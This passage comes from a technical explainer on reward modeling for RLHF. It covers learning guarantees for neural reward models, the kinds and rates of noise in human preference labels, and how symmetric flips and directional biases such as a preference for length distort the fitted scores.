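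The penalty per error was easy to estimate because the scoring function had the right form. More data will not correct a wrong form. A neural network can take many forms, so the theory has to cover how closely a network can match the true function and how much data that needs.

### A guarantee for a fixed set of answers

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, derived such a result. In their setting, each prompt is a list of d numbers, and the same finite set of possible answers is available for every prompt. They make three main assumptions:

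- Each answer's true score is a bounded, smooth function of the prompt. A number β measures the smoothness (it has nothing to do with the β in DPO). Roughly, β = 2 means that the second derivatives are bounded.
- The comparisons connect all the answers well, so that the spectral gap stays above a fixed positive number.
- Raters follow a known ranking model, such as Bradley–Terry.

They also make the scores for each prompt sum to zero, which fixes the arbitrary constant. The estimate is the network with the highest likelihood.

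The proof splits the shortfall in likelihood into two parts. Approximation error is the part that remains with unlimited data, because no network of the chosen size matches the true function exactly. Sampling error comes from fitting a limited number of comparisons, and it grows with the size of the network. If M sets the network's depth and N is the number of comparisons, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, approximation error shrinks as M^(−2β/d) and sampling error grows as M/√N. The best M makes the two equal, which gives

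squared error ≤ constant × N^(−β/(d+2β)).

The squared error here is summed over the possible answers and averaged over prompts.

The proof gets from likelihood to scores by dividing by the curvature of the loss and by the spectral gap, so the bound can get much worse when either is small. Under Bradley–Terry, the curvature is the probability of winning times the probability of losing. It is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.0066 at a margin of 5, where a large change in the margin barely affects the likelihood. The spectral gap is small in the chain from A to D above, an example from Luo and colleagues. Almost none of the comparisons there involve D, so the bound gets worse in proportion to the number of comparisons.

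With β = 2 and d = 10, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the bound on the squared error takes 2⁷ = 128 times as much data. With d = 1,000, it takes 2⁵⁰², or about 10¹⁵¹, times as much. Language models represent texts as lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the bound can't explain why reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons. The likely explanation is that preferences depend on far fewer directions within those lists, but the theorem doesn't assume this.

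The theorem also assumes a fixed set of answers, which makes it less applicable to language models. Each answer has its own function of the prompt, so the theorem covers new prompts but not new answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. Even if raters compared every pair of answers equally often, the spectral gap could be at most 2/(n − 1), where n is the number of answers.

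### From accurate scores to good choices

A reward model with inaccurate scores can still rank the best answer first. Luo and colleagues therefore also bound the regret, which is the gap in true score between the best answer and the answer the model ranks first, averaged over prompts.

The argument separates prompts where the best answer leads by at most η from the rest. On these close calls, a wrong choice between two closely matched answers gives a regret of at most η. On other prompts, a wrong choice requires a score error of at least η, and the share of prompts with such errors is at most proportional to the squared error divided by η². Choosing η to balance these two contributions gives a regret bound proportional to the squared error to the power 1/3.

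Fewer close calls give a better bound. In Luo and colleagues' margin condition, the share of prompts where the best answer's win probability is within t of one half is at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). The number α lies between 0 and 1, and larger values mean clearer preferences. If the win probabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, for example, α is 1/2, and 10% of prompts fall within 0.05 of one half. The exponent on the squared error then rises from 1/3 to 1/(3 − 2α). For β = 2 and d = 10, this has a large effect:

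| Clarity of preferences | Exponent on squared error | Data needed to halve the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 1/3 | 2.1 million times as much |
| α = 1/2 | 1/2 | 16,384 times as much |
| α close to 1 | close to 1 | about 128 times as much |

The benefit of clear preferences is smaller than the table shows, because the first row can be improved without any condition. If the model picks the wrong answer, the errors in the two answers' scores must add up to at least the true margin between them. The regret is therefore at most √2 times the square root of the squared error, which gives an exponent of 1/2. Luo and colleagues' result improves on this only if α is above 1/2. Combining the two arguments gives an exponent of 1/(2 − α), so clear preferences still help.

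Both experiments by Luo and colleagues used artificial data. Each prompt was a random point with ten coordinates and had two possible answers. One answer's score was a sine function of the prompt, and the other's was the negative of that score. The networks trained on 16,384 comparisons. The first experiment varied the width from 4 to 4,096 units and the depth from 3 to 13 layers. Regret first fell as the networks grew and then rose, as the theory predicts, but a wide range of sizes did almost equally well.

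The theorem does not help in choosing the network's actual size. For β = 2 and this amount of data, its formulas give a network about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep.

In the second experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. As the altered share grew, regret on clean test data rose and varied more between runs. They take this as support for clear preferences and for filtering out ambiguous comparisons. But the new probabilities average 0.5 and are unrelated to which answer is better, so the altered labels are effectively random, and the experiment measures the harm from random labels. They would have had to bring the true scores closer together to test the margin condition, and they didn't try filtering.

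### A guarantee that covers new answers

Sun and colleagues allow answers outside a fixed set. They assume that a known function turns any prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and that the true score is a smooth function of this list. A neural network learns the score function from comparisons. Answers with similar embeddings have similar scores, so the theorem applies to answers that no rater has seen.

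The theorem bounds the error in the predicted win probabilities, measured by the log-likelihood they lose relative to the true ones, with a cap on very large losses. Ignoring logarithms, this error shrinks as

n^(−(1+a)β/((1+a)β+d)),

where n is the number of comparisons. The number a, between 0 and 1, is larger when fewer comparisons are lopsided. With β = 2 and d = 10, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data if a = 0 and about 11 times as much if a = 1.

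Sun and colleagues then convert the error in the probabilities into an error in the margins, again by dividing by the curvature. The same small error in a probability produces a margin error about 25 times as large at a win probability of 0.99 as at 0.5. They conclude that raters should compare answers with fairly similar scores.

The two papers have different aims, which explains the apparent conflict with Luo and colleagues' preference for clear comparisons. A lopsided comparison shows which answer is better but gives little information about the size of the margin. To learn a weight in a shared scoring function, the best comparisons are between close and lopsided. For a single weight, the information in a comparison is proportional to the squared margin times the curvature. This product is highest at a margin of about 2.4, or a win probability of 92%. A comparison at that margin gives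 as much information as 7.5 comparisons at a margin of 0.5, or 2.6 at a margin of 5.

The theorem applies to a small network trained on top of a frozen language model. Developers usually fine-tune the language model as well, so the embedding changes during training, and the true score may not be a smooth function of the embedding they started with. The bound also covers only the kind of pairs in the training data. If raters only compare answers to the same prompt with each other, the bound doesn't guarantee anything about margins between answers to different prompts.

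*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a different kind of guarantee, which doesn't need smoothness but assumes that the true scoring function belongs to a known finite collection. Under that assumption, the sum of the squared margin errors over all the compared pairs stays below a constant times the logarithm of the collection's size, however many comparisons there are. A network with a million 16-bit weights can represent up to 2^16,000,000 functions, and the natural logarithm of that is about 11 million, so the bound is useless for such a network with 10,000 comparisons. The bound also covers only pairs that raters compared.

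### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that developers often don't need accurate margins. In best-of-n selection, for example, a language model generates n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves this choice unchanged.

The argument doesn't extend to all of RLHF, which maximizes the average score. Suppose one language model's answers score 2 half the time and 0 half the time, while another's always score 0.9. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.9. Taking the square root of every score keeps the answers in the same order but gives the second model the higher average, 0.95 against 0.71. The size of the gaps between scores also determines how far RLHF moves the language model from its reference version.

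To learn the order from imperfect labels, Sun and colleagues assume that raters are right at least half the time, and more often when the true margin is larger. The true order is then the one most likely to agree with a new label. Their formal guarantee is much weaker than this suggests. If a model agreed with 99.75% of new labels, the guarantee would ensure the correct order for at most 80% of pairs, and no model can agree that often when a sizeable share of the labels are wrong.

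If only the order matters, an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley–Terry loss. The classifier sees one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the log-odds of winning serve as its score. Suppose answers A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each faces one of the other two at random. Their chances of winning are 0.81, 0.50 and 0.19, which give log-odds of 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The order is right, but the margins between neighbors are 1.42 instead of 1. The order can go wrong if good answers tend to face stronger opponents than bad ones.

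Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in over 12,000 training runs. Six language models wrote answers to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models served as the raters and supplied the "true" scores for the evaluation. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt.

The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of labels disagreed with the true order. At higher error rates, up to 38%, the classifiers lost less performance. With about 30% of labels wrong, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Sun and colleagues suggest that a classifier has an easier target because it learns an average over opponents.

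The simulated raters preferred the better answer with a probability equal to the logistic function of a multiple of the true margin, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Their "errors" are randomness that the model already includes, so these results don't show that classifiers cope better with careless or biased raters. The classifiers' advantage must come from how the two methods learn from limited data. All the runs used the same settings for each type of model, and tuning those settings might change the comparison.

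They also compared answers to different prompts, which improved the reward models. The gain was largest when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality, and mostly disappeared when the pairs were the best and worst of ten answers. This fits the calculation above, in which very small margins provide little information. However, a simulated rater has a numerical score for every answer, so it can compare a recipe with a proof as easily as it can compare two recipes. These results don't show whether people can do this reliably.

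### Adding a score for each item

Sports combine the two situations. Players compete repeatedly, so each can have a free score, but the conditions change from match to match. In *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026) give item j in comparison e the score

uⱼ + f(xₑⱼ),

where uⱼ is the item's own utility, xₑⱼ lists its features in that comparison, and f is a neural network shared by all items. They put these scores into the Plackett–Luce formula and call the result the Deep Heterogeneous Ranking model. A standard reward model is the special case in which every utility is zero.

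The two parts are identifiable if the comparisons connect all the items, f is continuous, and the features vary independently with a continuous distribution that is the same for every item. The utilities must also sum to zero and f must average zero, to fix the constants. When two players have the same features, f cancels and their win probabilities depend only on their utilities. When the same two players meet under different conditions, the change in their win probabilities reveals f. Identification fails if a feature never changes. The effect of a player's height, for example, could be assigned to either part without changing any prediction. An answer's text is also fixed, so comparisons can't separate its own utility from the effect of its text.

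Luo, Fang and colleagues illustrate the model with three tennis players whose utilities are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. A player's age adds 3 to this utility at 25 and nothing at 20 or 30.

| Match | Scores | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| A at 25 against B at 25 | 4 and 3 | A, 73% |
| B at 25 against C at 20 | 3 and −1 | B, 98% |
| C at 25 against A at 30 | 2 and 1 | C, 73% |

In an example with three players, A is likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle with one fixed score per player. Adding a linear age effect doesn't help, because B is likely to beat C only if the effect per year is above −0.2, and C is likely to beat A only if it is below −0.4.

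The cycle appears because the table treats A at 25 and A at 30 as the same item. Under fixed conditions, the scores still put everyone in a single order. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that no set of scores can reproduce a true cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The three options would need three separate pairwise probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model has only two free parameters to produce them.

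With n items and N comparisons, Luo, Fang and colleagues bound the error in both f and the utilities by

N^(−β/(2β+d)) + √(n/N),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning the function and the second is the cost of learning n separate utilities. The first has the same exponent as the 2025 result of Luo, Ge and colleagues, but it bounds the error itself, whereas theirs bounds the squared error. With β = 2 and d = 10, halving the first term's contribution to the squared error takes about 11 times as much data, compared with 128 in the earlier theorem. Up to logarithms, no method can do better under these smoothness assumptions.

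They tested the model on 21,385 professional matches between 389 players, with 66 features, including the surface, the player's age and recent serving statistics. They trained on matches up to June 2023, used the following year for tuning, and predicted the winners of matches from June 2024 to July 2025:

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one score per player | 60.7% |
| Player utility plus a linear function of features | 63.4% |
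| Neural network on features only | 63.8% |
| Player utility plus a neural network | 64.6% |

The network performed better without individual player scores than Bradley–Terry did with them. Some features, such as a player's seeding, already summarize past results, so they partly replace a player score. These features also differ systematically between players, which violates the identifiability assumption. The predictions can still be good, but the model separates a player's own utility from the effect of conditions less reliably.

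The utilities help little in reward models, because most answers appear in only one comparison. The model fits leaderboards better, since the items there are language models that compete repeatedly. If two language models answer the same prompt, the prompt's features cancel, but features of the answers, such as length, do not. Length also depends on which language model wrote the answer, so the independence assumption fails here too.

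### Training and using a real reward model

Two of the three neural-network theorems apply only to networks that exactly maximize the likelihood of the training data, while Sun and colleagues' theorem allows a small shortfall. Luo, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may stop at a local optimum, and they present their bound as a baseline for the best achievable performance. Developers who stop training after one pass through the data aren't trying to reach that maximum.

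The theorems also cover plain feedforward networks, whose size or number of active weights depends on the amount of data. A fine-tuned language model is a transformer, which is more complicated, and starts from weights learned on huge amounts of text. This earlier training is probably a large part of why a few thousand comparisons can be enough, but none of the theorems includes it.

The theorems bound a reward model's average error, but developers use reward models to find the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of answers and scores the rest 10 points too high. Its average squared error is only 0.1. But a random set of 500 answers has a 39% chance of containing at least one overrated answer, and best-of-500 selection would then probably choose an overrated one.

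## How noisy are human comparisons, and what kinds of noise are there?

Two people who compare the same answers often choose differently, and the same person may choose differently on another day. Papers on reward models call all of this noise. Part of it is the randomness already included in the Bradley–Terry model, part is error, and part comes from people wanting different things. The disagreement rate doesn't show how much each contributes.

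### Five processes that share one name

If answer A scores Δ = 1 higher than answer B, A's Bradley–Terry win probability σ(Δ) is 73.1%. Two raters who independently follow the model then make the same choice with probability 0.731² + 0.269² = 0.607. They disagree in 39% of comparisons even though neither has made a mistake under the model.

The other four processes reverse some of these choices. The flip rate ε is the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the preference the ranking model generated.

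| Source of noise | Probability that the label favours A | Example with Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry randomness | σ(Δ) | 0.731 |
| One constant flip rate ε | ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) | 0.685 if ε = 0.1 |
| Flip rate εᵣ that depends on the rater | εᵣ + (1 − 2εᵣ)σ(Δ) | 0.722 for a careful rater (εᵣ = 0.02), 0.546 for a careless one (εᵣ = 0.4) |
| Symmetric flip rate ε(x, A, B) that depends on the instance | ε(x, A, B) + (1 − 2ε(x, A, B))σ(Δ) | 0.722 for two short greetings (0.02), 0.592 for two long proofs (0.3) |
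| Directional bias, with flip rate ε_A after a choice of A and ε_B after a choice of B | (1 − ε_A)σ(Δ) + ε_B(1 − σ(Δ)) | If 20% of choices of the shorter answer flip: 0.585 when A is shorter, 0.785 when A is longer |

Constant flips are the easiest to simulate. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the two answers in each training pair with a fixed probability of up to 0.30, independently of the other pairs. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to a constant flip rate of 5% because a random answer reverses the rater's preference half the time.

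If developers assign raters at random and collect one label per pair, labels from a mix of careful and careless raters look the same as labels flipped at a constant rate. Nine raters who each flip 2% of their labels and one who flips 50% produce an average flip rate of 6.8%. Developers can tell the two cases apart only if they record who supplied each label.

Symmetric flips move every win probability toward 50%, but not past it as long as the flip rate is below one half. Two equally good answers still each win half the time. Directional bias can make the worse answer win more often. In the table's example, a short answer would win only 40% of its comparisons with an equally good longer one.

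Real labels can contain several of these kinds of noise at once. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) borrows a formula from psychometrics in which a labelling error is the sum of the instance's difficulty, the rater's stable tendencies and situational noise that changes between sessions. In one of its examples, careful raters could disagree about the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" because "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. The formula describes error but doesn't give the size of each part.

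### Disagreement in which no label is wrong

Suppose 60% of raters always prefer detailed answers and 40% always prefer brief ones. A detailed answer then beats a brief one in 60% of comparisons, and every label is correct for the person who gave it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters who all share the same scores would also produce 60% if the detailed answer scored 0.41 higher. The two cases look the same if each rater judges the pair once. They differ when each rater judges it twice, because raters with fixed tastes always repeat their choice, while Bradley–Terry raters repeat it 52% of the time.

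*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats the win rate as the share of the population that prefers one answer to another. On that reading, fitting one set of scores to people who disagree is a form of voting, and the choice of voting rule needs its own justification.

Raters may also label a comparison without having a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, rewording them and changing their order to find such labels. These checks can't detect raters who interpret a question differently but consistently. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent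 answers, and will still disagree with one who reads it as "emotionally supportive".

Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human feedback. This changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would change some majorities, but the researchers also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, which random carelessness would not explain.

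### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. More recent figures are similar. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on professional work, raters agreed 71% of the time, even though they were experts in the relevant occupation and averaged over an hour per comparison. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 randomly chosen samples.

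*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to compare legal documents written by a language model at three intended levels of quality. A lawyer's choice between two levels matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. The lawyers usually saw different documents from the same levels, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between the documents.

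Even the same person is not very consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. If all of them were reversals, the result could be explained by either a Bradley–Terry win probability of 80% on every pair or a 20% flip rate with no other randomness. The sample is small, but people agreed with themselves no more often than different people agreed with each other in some of the other studies.

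Raw agreement percentages are hard to compare when raters can call a tie or say how strongly they prefer an answer. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The quadratic weighted version penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so strong preferences for opposite answers count far more than ratings one point apart.

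In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated weighted kappas for two datasets built mainly from real users' requests. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs, and kappa was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 5, in about 12,000 pairs, and the differences between the two answers' scores gave a kappa of 0.389. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These shares leave out pairs on which every rater chose a tie or had only a slight preference.

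Much higher figures can come from filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for over 40,000 comparisons. They collected three to five labels for each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. This kind of selection can produce agreement even from random labels, since if five people answered a two-way question by tossing coins, at least three would always agree. Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control, but we can't tell from the published kappa how much of the agreement is due to those and how much to the filtering.

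The choice of raters matters too. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, though they didn't always pick opposite winners. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This doesn't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences, because, ignoring ties, four raters with the same preferences who independently reversed 18% of their labels would produce the same figure.

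Many datasets don't allow such checks because they record only one label per pair or publish only the combined result. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes an exception, the Community Alignment dataset, which includes 2,582 prompts judged by at least ten people each. That is enough to estimate roughly how opinion splits on each prompt.

### What raters disagree about

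To find the causes of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues first studied 100 disputed pairs from each dataset to develop a list of ten categories. Three of them then classified 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the main ones overlap:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Implication for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% | Raters want different lengths, so a single winner hides a real split |
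| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% | As for length, the best answer depends on the reader |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% | Both labels can be right, each for a different reading of the request |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | More raters would measure the split but would not remove it |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Developers must choose a policy |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | A rater may have missed a mistake, and checking could correct the label |

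Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater error, and that style or an unclear prompt plays a part in more than 75% of them. This is good evidence against treating every minority label as a mistake. Developers who keep only the majority's choice discard the split among raters, which a soft label would preserve.

The evidence doesn't show how many labels are wrong, though. The researchers inferred the causes from the disputed pairs, and their classifications agreed only moderately (kappa was 0.59 and 0.58). They also excluded pairs with only slight preferences, where the Bradley–Terry model predicts the most random disagreement. Even when two answers differ in length, a rater may have chosen between them for another reason. Repeated judgments by the same raters would show how much of the disagreement reflects lasting tastes.

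### Published estimates of wrong labels

Some estimates of noise are much higher. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 38.97% of samples are noisy in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 47.77% in SHP, which comes from online forums. Their estimates for three other datasets are far lower: 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 3.58% for HelpSteer and 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

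These numbers are the shares of samples that a program called Cleanlab flagged. Cleanlab takes a classifier's predictions for examples outside its training data and flags labels that those predictions strongly contradict. A flag can mean that the rater made a mistake, that the classifier did, or that the choice was close. In describing their method, Pan and colleagues don't name the classifier or mention anyone checking the flagged labels.

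The HH-RLHF dataset has about 161,000 training pairs, but Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, almost exactly twice as many. This suggests that the classifier judged each answer on its own as a winner or a loser. If so, it would contradict many correct labels, because a good answer can lose to a better one. If the quality of each answer were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and raters always picked the better of two answers, the best possible classifier that sees one answer at a time would still disagree with 25% of the labels.

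Other results suggest 39% is too high, at least for random errors. If raters reversed 39% of labels at random, no reward model could match more than 61% of new labels from the same source. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on HH-RLHF without adding noise and matched 68% of held-out labels with the standard method and 72% with their own. If the test labels are as noisy as the training labels, random reversals can't exceed about 28%. This limit doesn't apply to directional bias, because a reward model can learn to predict the bias along with the preference.

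Two other model-based estimates for HH-RLHF are lower. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) uses a noise-resistant version of DPO to estimate that about 25% of the data are contaminated. In *RLTHF* (2025), a trained model's predictions differed from 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Reversing those labels before DPO training led to higher win rates, so the reversals seem to have helped on balance, though some of the original labels may have been correct.

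The often repeated claim that 20–40% of public preference labels are corrupt has a similar weakness. *Two Minds Better Than One* cites it from earlier papers and doesn't measure it directly. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) suggests another reason for HH-RLHF's poor reputation. When the researchers randomly flipped labels, predictions for HH-RLHF moved toward 50% faster than for most other datasets. This may mean the original labels were noisier, but HH-RLHF also contains many more pairs of similar answers, and raters would often disagree on those without making any error.

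None of these estimates directly measures human error. Measuring it would require comparisons with known right answers, or a random sample of labels that careful experts judge again. Low estimates can also mislead. UltraFeedback's labels, for example, come from a language model, and another model may predict them easily because it shares the first model's biases.

### Does the error rate depend on the answers?

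The most direct human evidence on length comes from an experiment by Yang and colleagues. In their original data, the document of higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, which made it impossible to separate the effects of length and quality. They kept the best documents and had the language model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. Twelve lawyers who had already judged the original pairs then judged 300 of the altered ones. The best documents' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

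Yang and colleagues estimate the part played by length by assuming that being longer helps the better document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

- win rate before = 50% + Q + L
- win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Here L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. Solving gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage. The estimate of L is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.7 to 20.5 points. In the original comparisons, the size of the length difference had no clear effect on how often the better document won. It won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

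This shows that length, or something associated with it, changes lawyers' choices. As Yang and colleagues point out, those choices aren't necessarily errors, because the longer versions may contain more useful material.

There is weaker evidence that people prefer agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

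The cases in which the user is wrong are more telling, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The bias therefore depends on the subject and on how the data were collected. The analysis is also correlational, since the researchers didn't vary an answer's agreeableness while keeping the rest of the answer the same, as Yang and colleagues tried to do with length.

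Raters rarely give such reasons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that stylistic factors appeared in 5.9% of raters' written justifications and sycophantic factors in 1.4%. Its researchers had told raters to focus on substance, and they take these figures as a sign that the guidance worked. But people may not notice what influences them, so experiments that change the answers are better evidence than stated reasons.

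When a language model compares two answers, their order can strongly affect which one it prefers. Jha showed three open-weight models the same pairs in both orders, and they reversed their preference in 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of comparisons. Human raters in HelpSteer3-Preference showed almost no average tendency to favour the first or second answer.

Evidence on whether people are noisier when the options are close in quality is mixed and harder to interpret. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest, people repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". This difference could easily be chance, because there were only 46 and 29 comparisons. Before Yang and colleagues changed the documents' lengths, lawyers chose the excellent document over an intermediate one 74.4% of the time and over a good one 64.2% of the time.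 Jha, by contrast, found that disagreement between experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref barely changed with the quality gap between the two language models that wrote the answers. But that gap is a difference in the models' overall quality, and a strong model can still write a poor answer to a particular prompt.

Bradley–Terry randomness alone would make judgments less consistent on close pairs, so even a clear effect of closeness wouldn't show that the flip rate varies. The lawyers' 74.4% and 64.2% correspond to margins of 1.07 and 0.58 with no flips at all. Showing that the flip rate varies would require finding more inconsistency on some pairs than their margins explain.

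None of the studies above varied the difficulty of checking an answer while holding the margin fixed, so the claim that difficulty adds noise rests mainly on plausibility. A rater is surely more likely to miss an error in a long proof than in a short greeting, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that errors in answers can be hard to detect.

Most experiments on correcting noise avoid these uncertainties by simulating the errors. *Two Minds Better Than One* reverses 20% or 40% of pairs at random. Pan and colleagues argue that the flip rate depends on the instance, but in their tests that vary the amount of noise, it depends only on whether the true label is positive or negative. Simulated flips let researchers compare a method's output with known labels, but they don't show whether human errors follow the same pattern. Random reversals also leave out the effects of length and agreeableness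 found in human choices.

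## What does each kind of noise do to the learned scores?

Raters may pick the worse answer out of carelessness or because it is longer. Both errors produce the same label, but they affect the learned scores differently.

### When the order survives

With a symmetric flip rate ε, an answer whose Bradley–Terry win probability is p has a recorded win rate of q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, as in the previous section's table. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

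q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

If ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so q and p are on the same side of one half. The majority still favours the better answer, even if the flip rate differs from pair to pair. At ε = ½, every pair splits evenly and the labels contain no information. Above one half, the majority favours the worse answer. *CleanRM* (2026) describes a related problem for reward models trained on single answers labelled good or bad. According to its theorem, wrong labels dominate the gradient where the flip rate is high, and the model memorizes them.

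The margins do change. A Bradley–Terry model that matches the recorded win rate has a margin of log(q / (1 − q)):

| True margin | Fitted margin, 10% flips | Fitted margin, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.83 |

Large margins shrink the most, because the recorded win rate can't exceed 1 − ε. The fitted margin stays below 2.20 with 10% of labels flipped and below 0.85 with 30% flipped, however much better one answer is.

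Directional bias can reverse the learned order of two answers. Suppose the longer answer is worse, with a margin of −0.5, so it should win 38% of comparisons. If raters pick the longer answer regardless of quality 30% of the time, it wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.378 = 56%, and the fitted margin is +0.26. With symmetric 30% flips, it would win 45%, and the fitted margin would be −0.20.

If raters pick the longer answer regardless of quality with probability b, the longer answer wins most comparisons whenever its true margin is above log(1 − 2b). For b = 0.1 the threshold is −0.22, so the bias reverses only close calls. For b = 0.3 it is −0.92, so a longer answer can win most comparisons even if unbiased raters would reject it up to 71% of the time. At b = 0.5 the longer answer always wins the majority.

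A bias toward the answer shown first is much easier to deal with than a preference for longer answers. If developers randomize the order, each answer benefits from the bias half the time. A rater who picks the first answer regardless of quality with probability b then produces the same win rates as a constant flip rate of b/2. Randomizing the order doesn't help with a preference for length, because an answer is the same length in either position.

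### Correct majorities can still give the wrong ranking

A Bradley–Terry model with one score per answer has to fit all the pairs at once. If the flip rate varies between pairs, the best-fitting scores can put two answers in the wrong order even when most labels for every pair are correct.

Answers A, B and C now have true scores of 1.2, 1 and −1. Raters compare each pair equally often. They make no errors when comparing A with B or B with C, but reverse 40% of their choices between A and C, perhaps because those two are hard to compare.

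| Comparison | True win probability | Recorded win rate | Prediction of fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| A over C | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The majority is right in all three comparisons, but the fitted model scores B 0.29 higher than A. At the best fit, the gradient for each score is zero, so each answer's predicted number of wins equals its recorded number. When every pair is compared equally often, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the model ranks the answers by total wins. In one round of three comparisons, A wins 0.55 + 0.58 = 1.13 times on average and B wins 0.45 + 0.88 = 1.33 times.

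The flips make C look almost as good as A. Since B beats C easily, the model scores B above A, even though A narrowly leads B in direct comparisons.

A flip rate of about 15% between A and C is enough to reverse the order. At 40%, raters would have to compare A with B more than three times as often as the other pairs to restore it. A constant flip rate ε on all three pairs would not change the ranking by total wins, because it multiplies every answer's total by 1 − 2ε and then adds the same number of wins to each.

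### How a shared scoring function spreads the error

Most reward-model datasets contain only two answers per prompt, so three-way conflicts like this are rare, but the scoring function's shared weights can produce the same kind of error.

In the small scoring function from the earlier sections, an answer gains 1 for each part of the question it addresses and loses 1 for each factual error. Suppose raters always notice a missing part but often overlook factual errors, so they reverse none of their choices when two answers differ by one part, but 30% when they differ by one error. The fitted weight for parts is then correctly 1, but the fitted penalty per error is only 0.37.

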